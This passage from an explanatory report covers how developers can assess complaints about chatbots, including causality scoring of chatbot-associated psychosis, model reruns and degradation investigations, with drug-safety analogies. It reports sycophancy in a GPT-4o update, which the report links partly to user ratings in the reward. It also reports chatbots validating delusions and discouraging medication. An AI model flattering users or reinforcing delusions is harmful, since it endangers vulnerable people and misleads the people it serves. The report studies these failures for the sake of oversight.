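4. Separate preference from effect. "I like GPT-4o better" needs no proof, because the user is the authority on it. "GPT-4o cured my insomnia" is a claim about cause and needs a comparison. "You took it away without asking me" is a complaint about how the company behaved, and the company can check that against its own records.
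5. Look for the people who did not join. The developer can draw a random sample of everyone who used the model in the past year, including those who switched or cancelled, and ask them all the same questions. The answers would give the share of users who report a serious loss, which no campaign could supply. The developer should also sample extra disabled users, since a random sample might include very few who rely on the model as an aid, and contact again some of those who don't reply.
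6. Apply one standard to harm and benefit. A simple check is to reverse the account. Suppose the person with irritable bowel syndrome had written that the symptoms began two weeks after they started using GPT-4o. The company would ask for medical records, and would want to know what else had changed that month. It should ask the same questions about the recovery.

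## Judging whether a model caused a reported harm

After sorting its testimonies, a developer must decide whether the model caused the serious harms they describe. Drug assessors judge each case separately, using the timing, the drug's known effects, other possible causes, and what happened if the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) or took it again (rechallenge). A 2008 review counted 34 methods for judging causation from this evidence, and two of them are often used.

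### Two ways to grade a case

Under the World Health Organization's system, the assessor weighs everything together and chooses one of six categories:

- certain: the timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it ended when the patient stopped the drug and, if necessary, returned on rechallenge
- probable: the timing and the recovery fit and other causes are unlikely, but there was no rechallenge
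- possible: the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event
- unlikely: the timing is improbable and other explanations are plausible
- conditional: the assessor is waiting for more information
- unassessable: the information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it

The Naranjo scale, which a Toronto team published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions worth between −1 and +2 points each. According to LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and the liver, a total of 9 or more makes a drug reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

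The Toronto team wanted a scale because assessors disagreed so much without one. When six of them sorted 63 cases by judgement alone, any two agreed on only 38% to 63% of the cases. They agreed much more often with the scale, but other teams have had less success. Two reviewers who applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries agreed on 45% of them. A later questionnaire from Liverpool did not solve the problem either. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors used it to grade 37 published cases, and agreement between pairs ranged from 57% to 97%. The choice of questionnaire also matters, as Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) point out in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, which compares ten of them.

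Missing information also lowers the score. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), experts scored 723 reports from the FDA's database. They gave 0 points for timing in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates, and 0 in every case for toxic drug levels, dose and earlier reactions. A report can therefore score low because it lacks details, even if the drug caused the harm.

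### Scoring one chatbot case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with unusually good records. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant and, for attention deficit disorder, the stimulant methylphenidate. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o and tried to find out whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

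She pressed the chatbot about her brother through another sleepless night. It told her that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but it also listed traces of him online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate and gave her antipsychotics. After seven days she went home, no longer delusional.

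Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to using ChatGPT, which by then ran GPT-5. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and returned to hospital for three days.

Pierre and colleagues do not give a Naranjo score. Here is how a cautious assessor and a generous one might score the first episode. "Don't know" always scores 0.

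| Question | Yes | No | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the person started the product? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the person stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the person restarted? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
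| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find toxic levels in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 9. Had the person reacted similarly to an earlier exposure? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2 (possible) | 7 (probable) |

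The two assessors disagree most about question 4. Ms. A's delusions returned after she went back to ChatGPT, which looks like a positive rechallenge, but she was using a different model, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She was also short of sleep, back on the stimulant and off the antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The scoring rules call for 0 when the result is ambiguous, so the cautious answer, 0, is better.

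Question 3 has the same weakness. In hospital she was separated from the chatbot, but she also slept, was given antipsychotics and stopped taking the stimulant. Her conviction grew as the night's conversation went on, which the generous assessor counts as a dose effect, but she was also getting more tired. On question 1, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists several other published cases, though an assessor could reasonably find them inconclusive.

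"Possible" therefore seems the fairer verdict. The WHO system gives the same verdict because sleep loss and a stimulant could also explain the psychosis. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes an outside neuropsychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, who thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

### Where the questions fail

Two of the ten questions have no real equivalent for a chatbot, because no laboratory test can measure a toxic level of reassurance and there is no placebo chatbot that feels like a conversation but cannot influence the user. A first-time user who never goes back will also score 0 on questions 4 and 9. Even if every other answer points to the chatbot, the total can only reach 8, which is too low for a "definite" rating. The rules allow a "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge if the link is already well known, but the link between chatbots and psychosis is not.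 A developer that waits for a "definite" case before acting may therefore never act.

In some ways, though, a transcript is better than a blood test. It records everything the model wrote and when, so an assessor can check whether the user or the model first raised an idea. This matters for Ms. A, who seems to have started by looking for a version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". If she already believed in it before she opened ChatGPT, even the 2 points for timing are in doubt. The transcript also preserves the model's warnings, which an angry or grieving relative might leave out. But it usually won't record how much the user slept or what drugs they took.

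### Three claims in one complaint

The report "ChatGPT made my sister psychotic" combines three claims that need different evidence: that the model said certain things, that its words made her worse, and that another model would not have done the same.

A transcript can establish what the model wrote, especially if the company's own logs match it. Ms. A's chat logs leave little doubt about what GPT-4o wrote.

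The second is much harder. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, that a psychiatric problem leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the problem worse. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and may spend the extra hours talking to a chatbot because no one else is awake, so the heavy use would be partly a symptom of the mania.

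It helps if investigators can check a step that links the model's words to the harm. Abesadze and colleagues summarise the case of a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot, "Noah", agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take his medicine. His illness had seemed resistant to treatment, but he improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and arranged other support. The missed doses link the chatbot's words to his lack of recovery, though the chatbot need not have caused the original illness.

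A chatbot may contribute to a harm even when the harm has another obvious cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania came from drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it may have made the episode worse or longer.

Flathers, Roux and Torous have proposed names for the roles a chatbot can play. A catalyst sets off new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. A coauthor develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. An object is what a delusion is about, as when someone believes that ChatGPT is testing them.

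Bergson and colleagues applied these categories to the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They counted 18 amplifiers, 6 objects, 3 catalysts and no coauthors, and one patient fitted none of the categories. Although most of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, the raters concluded that the chatbot had started the illness in only three cases. The absence of coauthors may be weak evidence about chatbots, because the raters were reading doctors' notes, and seeing a story develop usually requires a transcript.

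The categories also overlap. GPT-4o could have been a catalyst for Ms. A, who had no history of psychosis, and a coauthor, since it supplied details about digital resurrection. It was certainly an object of her delusions, but that category implies the least blame of the four, because people have long had delusions about televisions and radios that played no part in encouraging those beliefs.

One case rarely settles the second claim. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a drug signal typically takes more than one report. For chatbots, *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) calls for studies that follow affected people over time and notes that nobody has good data on the many heavy users who show no apparent harm.

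### Testing the model instead of the person

The most direct test of the second claim would be to have Ms. A use GPT-4o through another sleepless night and see whether the delusions returned, but no doctor should do this. She could end up back in hospital or worse, a person who is becoming psychotic may lose the ability to consent, and she can avoid the chatbot. Doctors sometimes restart a suspected drug because a patient badly needs it, but that reason doesn't apply to GPT-4o.

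Investigators can safely rerun the model, with permission to use the transcript. They give it the conversation up to a certain message and look at its next reply, then do the same with another model. This tests the part of the third claim about what the other model would have said, but it can't show how Ms. A would have responded.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, did this with 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI grader checked the replies for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. These are the results for the delusion-related behaviours:

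| Replies | Share showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4, rerun | 15.6% |

The fair comparison is between the reruns of the two models, in which GPT-5.4's rate was about 35 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original conversations would overstate the improvement, at about 71 points, because GPT-4o's own rate fell by 36 points when the researchers reran it. They had chosen these stretches because the original replies were bad, and a chatbot's answers vary, so a second attempt was likely to look better. A company investigating a single complaint should likewise rerun the old model many times, because the reply in the complaint may have been unusually bad.

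The rerun also needs the whole conversation. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The rerun must also use the right version and settings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT's app with its programming interface, because people talk to the app while researchers almost always test the interface.

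Even a perfect rerun reuses the original user's messages, so it can't show how the user would have responded to a different model. If another model had challenged Ms. A in the first hour, she might have argued, gone to bed or opened another app.

### How models answer delusional messages

Other researchers have invented users, which lets them give every model the same messages. The simplest tests use one message at a time. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians rated replies to 79 psychotic messages and 79 similar but ordinary ones. For the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher with the psychotic messages. GPT-5 Auto did better, but clinicians still rated its replies to psychotic messages much worse than its replies to ordinary ones.

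Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models up to 116 turns of a conversation in which a chatbot had helped a fictional user to believe that reality was a simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies, and tended to get worse as the conversation got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies, and intervened more strongly when they had more of the conversation. Moore and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-related behaviour with more context. The two teams used different models and conversations, so a developer can't assume that either result applies to its own model.

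It is also unclear what the best reply would be. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user who slowly became psychotic. Four of the models never treated the user as possibly ill. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated him as possibly ill from day 21, but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 told him to step away on day 3, when he had mentioned little more than stress, poor sleep and worries about surveillance. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the model had not yet tried to explain or test his fears. Some clinicians might prefer it to waiting. A family who says that another model would have done better therefore needs to specify what a better reply would have been.

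Developers have released newer models since these tests. But the results show that models responded very differently to the same messages, so whether a reply was harmful depended partly on the model.

### Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

Olisaeloka and colleagues use "AI psychosis" as a provisional label for a real and preventable risk, while accepting that AI is not the only cause. Au Yeung and colleagues describe the practical reasons for recognising the condition. Doctors would be more likely to ask about chatbots, researchers could agree on what counts as a case, and regulators could start to log the harm. They also argue that the condition has a new element, since a chatbot can help build a delusion sentence by sentence.

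The main objection is that the name presumes a cause. *Digital Adverse Events* argues that the available evidence does not support the level of causality implied by "AI-induced psychosis", and that the label is too narrow. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", as does Pierre, according to UCSF (2026). *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes the condition as a familiar illness in a modern form, but concedes that chatbots make it easier to collude with a delusion. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous says that what clinics are seeing "seems very different" from what the press describes.

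For someone handling reports, the objection is stronger, though both sides have a point. The tests and transcripts show that some models encourage delusions, which is a good reason to fix those models, but they don't show that a model caused any particular person's illness. If a complaint form has a box for "AI psychosis", people can't report what happened without also accepting that AI caused it. It is better to record the delusions and the hospital admission as the event, and GPT-4o as the suspected product, so that an assessor can still decide that the two were unconnected.

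Like the drug term, the proposed alternative, "digital adverse event", does not presume a cause. But it covers events ranging from psychosis to social withdrawal, so a developer would learn very little from a total count. The paper therefore proposes classifying the events by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system.

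## Testing complaints that a model has got worse

When users complain that a new model is worse than the old one, developers can rerun the old model to check. But they have been slow to confirm some complaints that turned out to be right, usually because their own measurements looked fine.

### Three times users were right

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to an updated version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI does not say how many people got the update, but presumably nearly everyone who used GPT-4o that weekend did, since the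 rollout was complete.

The delay was only about three days, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. The company's offline evaluations, which are standard sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. OpenAI decided to trust these results, but none of its pre-launch checks measured sycophancy.

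The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, the score that training teaches a model to raise. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably made the sycophancy worse. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, and we would expect a model that has learned to win approval through flattery to get good ratings.

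The next case involved bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates from the company, describes one that degraded a "small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 3 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic announced both on 9 September, five weeks after the first appeared, and thanked users whose detailed reports helped to find them. The technical account it published on 17 September describes three bugs in all.

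In March 2026 users began to complain about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. On 23 April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect | Why Anthropic did not catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly worse results, which seemed worth the extra speed |
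| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | It affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce |
| Instruction in the system prompt to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | The first tests showed no decline, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The model's weights had not changed, and programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic does not say what share of users each change affected, but the first change must have affected most of them, because most people kept the default.

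Anthropic started investigating in early March, but says the complaints were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. The full explanation came seven weeks after the first change, and about two weeks after Anthropic had reversed that change and fixed the bug.

Meanwhile, users had been gathering their own evidence. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD. It found that between late February and early March Claude had started to read less before editing code and to need more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data, because the product had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. The analysis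 and Cherny's reply may both be partly right. Anthropic confirmed that quality had suffered, but none of its three changes can explain a decline that began in February.

Another user in Nolan's article, a Microsoft researcher, said Claude Code was sloppy even though he had set its effort to the maximum. The lower default effort can't explain his experience, but the bug that deleted reasoning might. Details like this help engineers rule out causes.

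We know about these three episodes because the companies found faults and described them. Companies have less reason to write publicly about complaints that didn't lead them to a fault, so we can't tell from these cases how often users are right.

OpenAI's investigation of its coding assistant, Codex, is a partial exception. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults behind the complaints, but no single large one. One was a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, though it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had also become long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and its work got worse each time this happened. A user could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model just by having longer conversations.

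### How users get it wrong

People can misjudge whether a tool is helping them even after many hours of using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers chose at random whether AI could be used on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

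The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how long a task would have taken without AI, which they never saw. Someone who says "the old model would have got this right" is making a similar comparison from memory.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with 57 programmers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for those who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error include zero. The real benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. In May, METR (2026) called user surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. They are flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

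*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested more directly whether people notice when a model changes. In the study, 252 people used face-recognition software to match American Civil War portraits. Between searches, the software might switch between an old and a new model without notice. When asked whether it had switched, people were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

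Participants reported a change in 57.0% of answers when the model had changed and in 61.6% when it had not. Their reports were therefore no evidence of a change, even though the old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one only 20. But they rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, so their opinions of the results were more useful than their guesses about whether the model had changed. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might do better than these participants, who had only eight searches and mostly saw a different portrait each time.

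Users' standards can also rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on models with fixed versions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can choose the better answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes from the same people.

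Adjusting for the prompts' language, type and difficulty made little difference to this rise, but harder questions may still explain some of it, since the data did not include the prompts' text. In 2024, people who did choose one answer picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. A developer therefore shouldn't compare this month's thumbs-down rate with last year's. At the Arena's pace, a rejection rate of 17% in January would reach about 27% by July without any change to the model.

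However, opinion does not worsen for every company. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts about AI models. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share about Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. The bugs of August 2025 occurred while opinion of Anthropic's models was improving, so improving opinion does not rule out a fault.

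### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and in July a paper seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. The most striking early result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

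But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. The paper's coding test checked only whether the output would run exactly as written, not whether the code was correct. The June version did worse because it added text around its code.

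Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. AI as Normal Technology's test left out composites with a factor below 30. The revised paper sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version could recognise at least some of these easy cases, while the June version labelled almost every number composite. The June version had also largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4.

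So users were right that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but there was little evidence that it had lost an underlying ability. That doesn't help someone whose prompts have stopped working, but it means the developer may be able to fix the problem with further training or a different prompt.

Willison, a programmer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. After Anthropic explained the Claude Code problems, Willison (2026) wrote that those complaints were "grounded in real problems". The two sets of complaints sounded much alike, so a developer has to test such complaints to find out which explanation applies.

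### How to run the test

The company should start by listing everything that changed around the time the complaints began, including any changes to the weights, the system prompt, settings such as reasoning effort, and the hardware and software that run the model. Testing the weights alone would have found nothing wrong with Claude Code. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 switches for optional features. It also compared the exact input reaching the model across several months of software versions and found only two extra line breaks, which had no effect on performance.

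With users' permission, the company can then replay logged tasks several times on both the old and new versions. It should change one thing at a time. Anthropic found the 3% drop by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. The replay also has to recreate the conditions in which the problem occurred. Replaying Claude Code tasks in new sessions would not have triggered a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

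Next, people should compare pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote them. In some pairs, both answers should come from the same version. If people say that one answer is clearly worse in 20% of those pairs, the company knows they will see a difference that often even when the version has not changed.

Blind comparisons have their own limits. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 people compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 blind in 850 conversations, mostly about personal matters. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the rest were ties. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if people liked the models equally, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference. The evaluators also marked GPT-4o as sycophantic in 9% of conversations, compared with 2% for GPT-5. Asking people which answer they prefer could therefore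 have led a company to choose the more sycophantic model, so a company would need a separate test for sycophancy.

Making a comparison blind can also remove what users miss. VentureBeat describes a website where people could compare the same two models. Among those who posted their results, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. The site's creator had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because formatting made it too easy to tell them apart. But some users missed GPT-4o's longer, more expressive answers, and the test could not measure that loss. An average also could not show how much the change mattered to people who were attached to GPT-4o.

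Some effects take weeks to appear, so a replay won't find them. The company can look for them by keeping a randomly chosen "holdback group" of users on the old version after the release. News stories and rising standards should affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the update. The company must include everyone it assigned to each group in the comparison, even those who leave. In METR's second trial, one programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Leaving out people or tasks like these could hide the update's effect.

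Complaints are usually too rare to support this comparison on their own. Suppose a company keeps 1% of its 10 million users on the old version and normally receives 20 complaints per million users each week. Those 100,000 users will send about two complaints a week. The company will learn more from how often users retry a request or abandon a task, or from a short survey of both groups. It should not hold anyone back from an update that fixes a serious safety fault.

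### How a fault in 2% of requests disappears

Suppose a coding assistant handles 90% of requests successfully. A bug then affects the 2% of requests that resume an old session, and only 60% of those now succeed.

| Requests | Share of all requests | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed sessions | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Everything else | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| All requests | 100% | 90% | 89.4% |

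The overall success rate after the bug is (0.02 × 60%) + (0.98 × 90%) = 89.4%. If the rate normally moves up or down by a percentage point from day to day, nobody will notice a fall of 0.6 points. An average can stay almost the same while some people do much worse, as with the reformulated thyroid tablets.

More testing helps, but it is an inefficient way to find this bug. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to test about 40,000 requests on each version. If it tested only resumed sessions, about 30 on each would be enough.

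The share of users who notice the bug may also be much larger or smaller than the share of requests it affects. If the affected 2% of requests are spread randomly among users, someone who makes 50 requests has a 64% chance of encountering the bug at least once (1 − 0.98^50). If they all come from the same few users, almost everyone else will truthfully say that the assistant works as well as ever.

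The company should therefore break down its results by features such as session length, software version, hardware and language. OpenAI did this for Codex when it examined which features of a request were associated with users coming back. This analysis and separate tests of each type of hardware pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI stopped using.

But if a company checks 100 subgroups at the 5% level, about five will appear to differ by chance. Complaints can help it decide which subgroups to test first. If several users say the assistant forgets what it was doing when they come back from lunch, the company should test resumed sessions with new data.

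### When complaints justify a test

Several unconnected, specific complaints justify a test even when the dashboards look normal. Complaints are unconnected if the people who sent them did not get the idea from one another or from the same news story. They are specific if they describe something another person can look for. Five people who independently report that Codex switched to Korean mid-answer give a better reason to test than a thousand who repeat a popular post saying it has become stupid.

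The complaints are a reason to test the model, but they don't show that it has got worse. The users' explanations may also be wrong even if the problem is real. Laurenzo, for example, may have misread Claude's hidden reasoning, but the change in how Claude edited code was still worth investigating.

The testers who said that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off were not specific enough to meet this standard. OpenAI could have asked them for examples and used those to write a test. It has since promised to block launches on the basis of such judgements, even when the A/B tests look good.

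If a test finds nothing, the company should still stay open to new evidence. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a fault that entered Codex in a release on 1 October 2025 and that OpenAI's investigation later that month missed. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and instructions for reproducing the fault, and says it was fixed the next day.

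## Deciding whether to warn, modify, roll back or retire

A developer often has to act on complaints before anyone knows whether the model caused the harm. Drug regulators face the same problem, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out how they should get from a suspicion to a decision:

1. Detection: reviewers notice a possible link between a drug and an event.
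2. Validation: they check whether the link is new and whether the evidence justifies more work.
3. Confirmation: the country or committee member responsible for the drug decides within 30 days whether the EU's drug safety committee should take up the signal.
4. Prioritisation: the committee decides how urgent it is.
5. Assessment: the committee weighs all the available evidence, including trials. The company normally has two months to supply data, and the committee takes another two to assess them.
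6. Recommendation: the committee tells the company or the regulators what to do, which may be nothing.

To judge urgency, the committee considers how severe the reaction is, whether it is reversible, how many people take the drug and whether they include vulnerable groups. It also considers what would happen to patients who stopped taking the drug, and whether they have an alternative.

Regulators can impose measures to protect people before they finish assessing a problem. A company has three working days to notify them once it establishes that a problem may need urgent action. Regulators can also reopen a case, because calling a signal "refuted" means only that they could not establish a causal link at the time.

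The measures available to them run roughly from mild to severe:

- keep watching, or order a new study
- add the reaction to the label, or add a stronger warning
- write to doctors
- tell certain patients not to take the drug
- suspend sales
- withdraw the drug

Regulators have often withdrawn drugs on weak evidence. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. For 79 of them (83%), the evidence was case reports. Some of these withdrawals remain controversial because nobody clearly showed that the drug was responsible. The review covered only withdrawn drugs, so it could not show how often regulators received similar reports and rightly left a drug on sale.

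### What a mistaken warning cost

Varenicline (Chantix) helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in 2006 after trials with 4,690 patients had shown no sign of suicidal behaviour (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019, *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*). Reports of suicidal thoughts and aggression followed. The agency told the public about them in November 2007, issued an advisory in February 2008, and required a boxed warning, the strongest kind, in July 2009. It also ordered the manufacturers of varenicline and a similar drug to run a large trial.

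The trial assigned about 8,000 smokers at random to varenicline, the other drug, nicotine patches or a placebo. Half of them had a psychiatric diagnosis. FDA (2016) gives the results:

| | Varenicline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric problems, no diagnosis | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric problems, with a diagnosis | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Still not smoking at 24 weeks, no diagnosis | 25% | 11% |
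| Still not smoking at 24 weeks, with a diagnosis | 18% | 8% |

The placebo column helps explain why the reports were misleading. Nearly one in ten people with a psychiatric diagnosis had a significant problem while trying to quit without any drug. If they had been taking varenicline, they or their doctors might well have blamed it.

The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 but kept a milder one. Keeping a warning was reasonable because the trial did not fully clear the drug. Among people with a diagnosis, chance alone would produce the gap of 2.7 percentage points only about one time in twenty. The trial also enrolled only people whose illness was stable, so it could not show what varenicline does to someone in a crisis.

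Meanwhile, many smokers had stopped using an effective drug. In the year after the 2008 advisory, the number of patients taking varenicline in the US veterans' health system fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 to 10,182 a quarter, so most of the decline there came before the boxed warning. Over the same period, prescriptions in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38.0%. Use probably fell further among veterans because their health system had also added its own warnings and suicide checks after newspaper stories and a congressional hearing.

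Desai and colleagues estimate that the decline in varenicline use led to 454 deaths among veterans, but acknowledge that readers may find this speculative. They assume that use would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level, and they take the effects on quitting and death rates from studies of other populations. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* cites an estimate of 17,000 avoidable deaths a year across the United States. The drop in use is much better established than either estimate of deaths.

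The FDA still had good reason to warn people about varenicline in 2008. The early trials were too small and mostly too short to rule out a rare psychiatric reaction, and suicide is irreversible. A patient who knows about the risk can stop taking the drug if their mood changes. Smokers also had alternatives, and the number of veterans using nicotine replacement rose by 32.1% in the year after the advisory. The FDA left varenicline on sale and ordered a trial that could show the warning was wrong.

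The length of time the boxed warning stayed in place is harder to defend. Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, point out that in 2011 two studies commissioned by the FDA found no significant increase in psychiatric hospital admissions among people taking varenicline. The margins of error in one study still allowed for more than double the risk, so the agency had some reason to wait for the trial. But Davies and Thomas argue that patients and doctors would probably take a boxed warning to mean that the drug caused the problems. The FDA could have reworded the warning to make the uncertainty clear.

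Lifting a warning does not bring all the users back. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning from varenicline, 18,909 veterans a quarter were taking the drug, 58% of the peak. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* reports that prescriptions were rising before the removal and levelled off afterwards.

### What waiting cost

French regulators made the opposite mistake with benfluorex (Mediator), which the drug company Servier sold for diabetes and many people took to lose weight. It was chemically related to two appetite suppressants that left the market in 1997 because they damaged heart valves. *The Mediator° disaster* (2019), published by Prescrire, a French drug journal that had long criticised the product, describes what followed.

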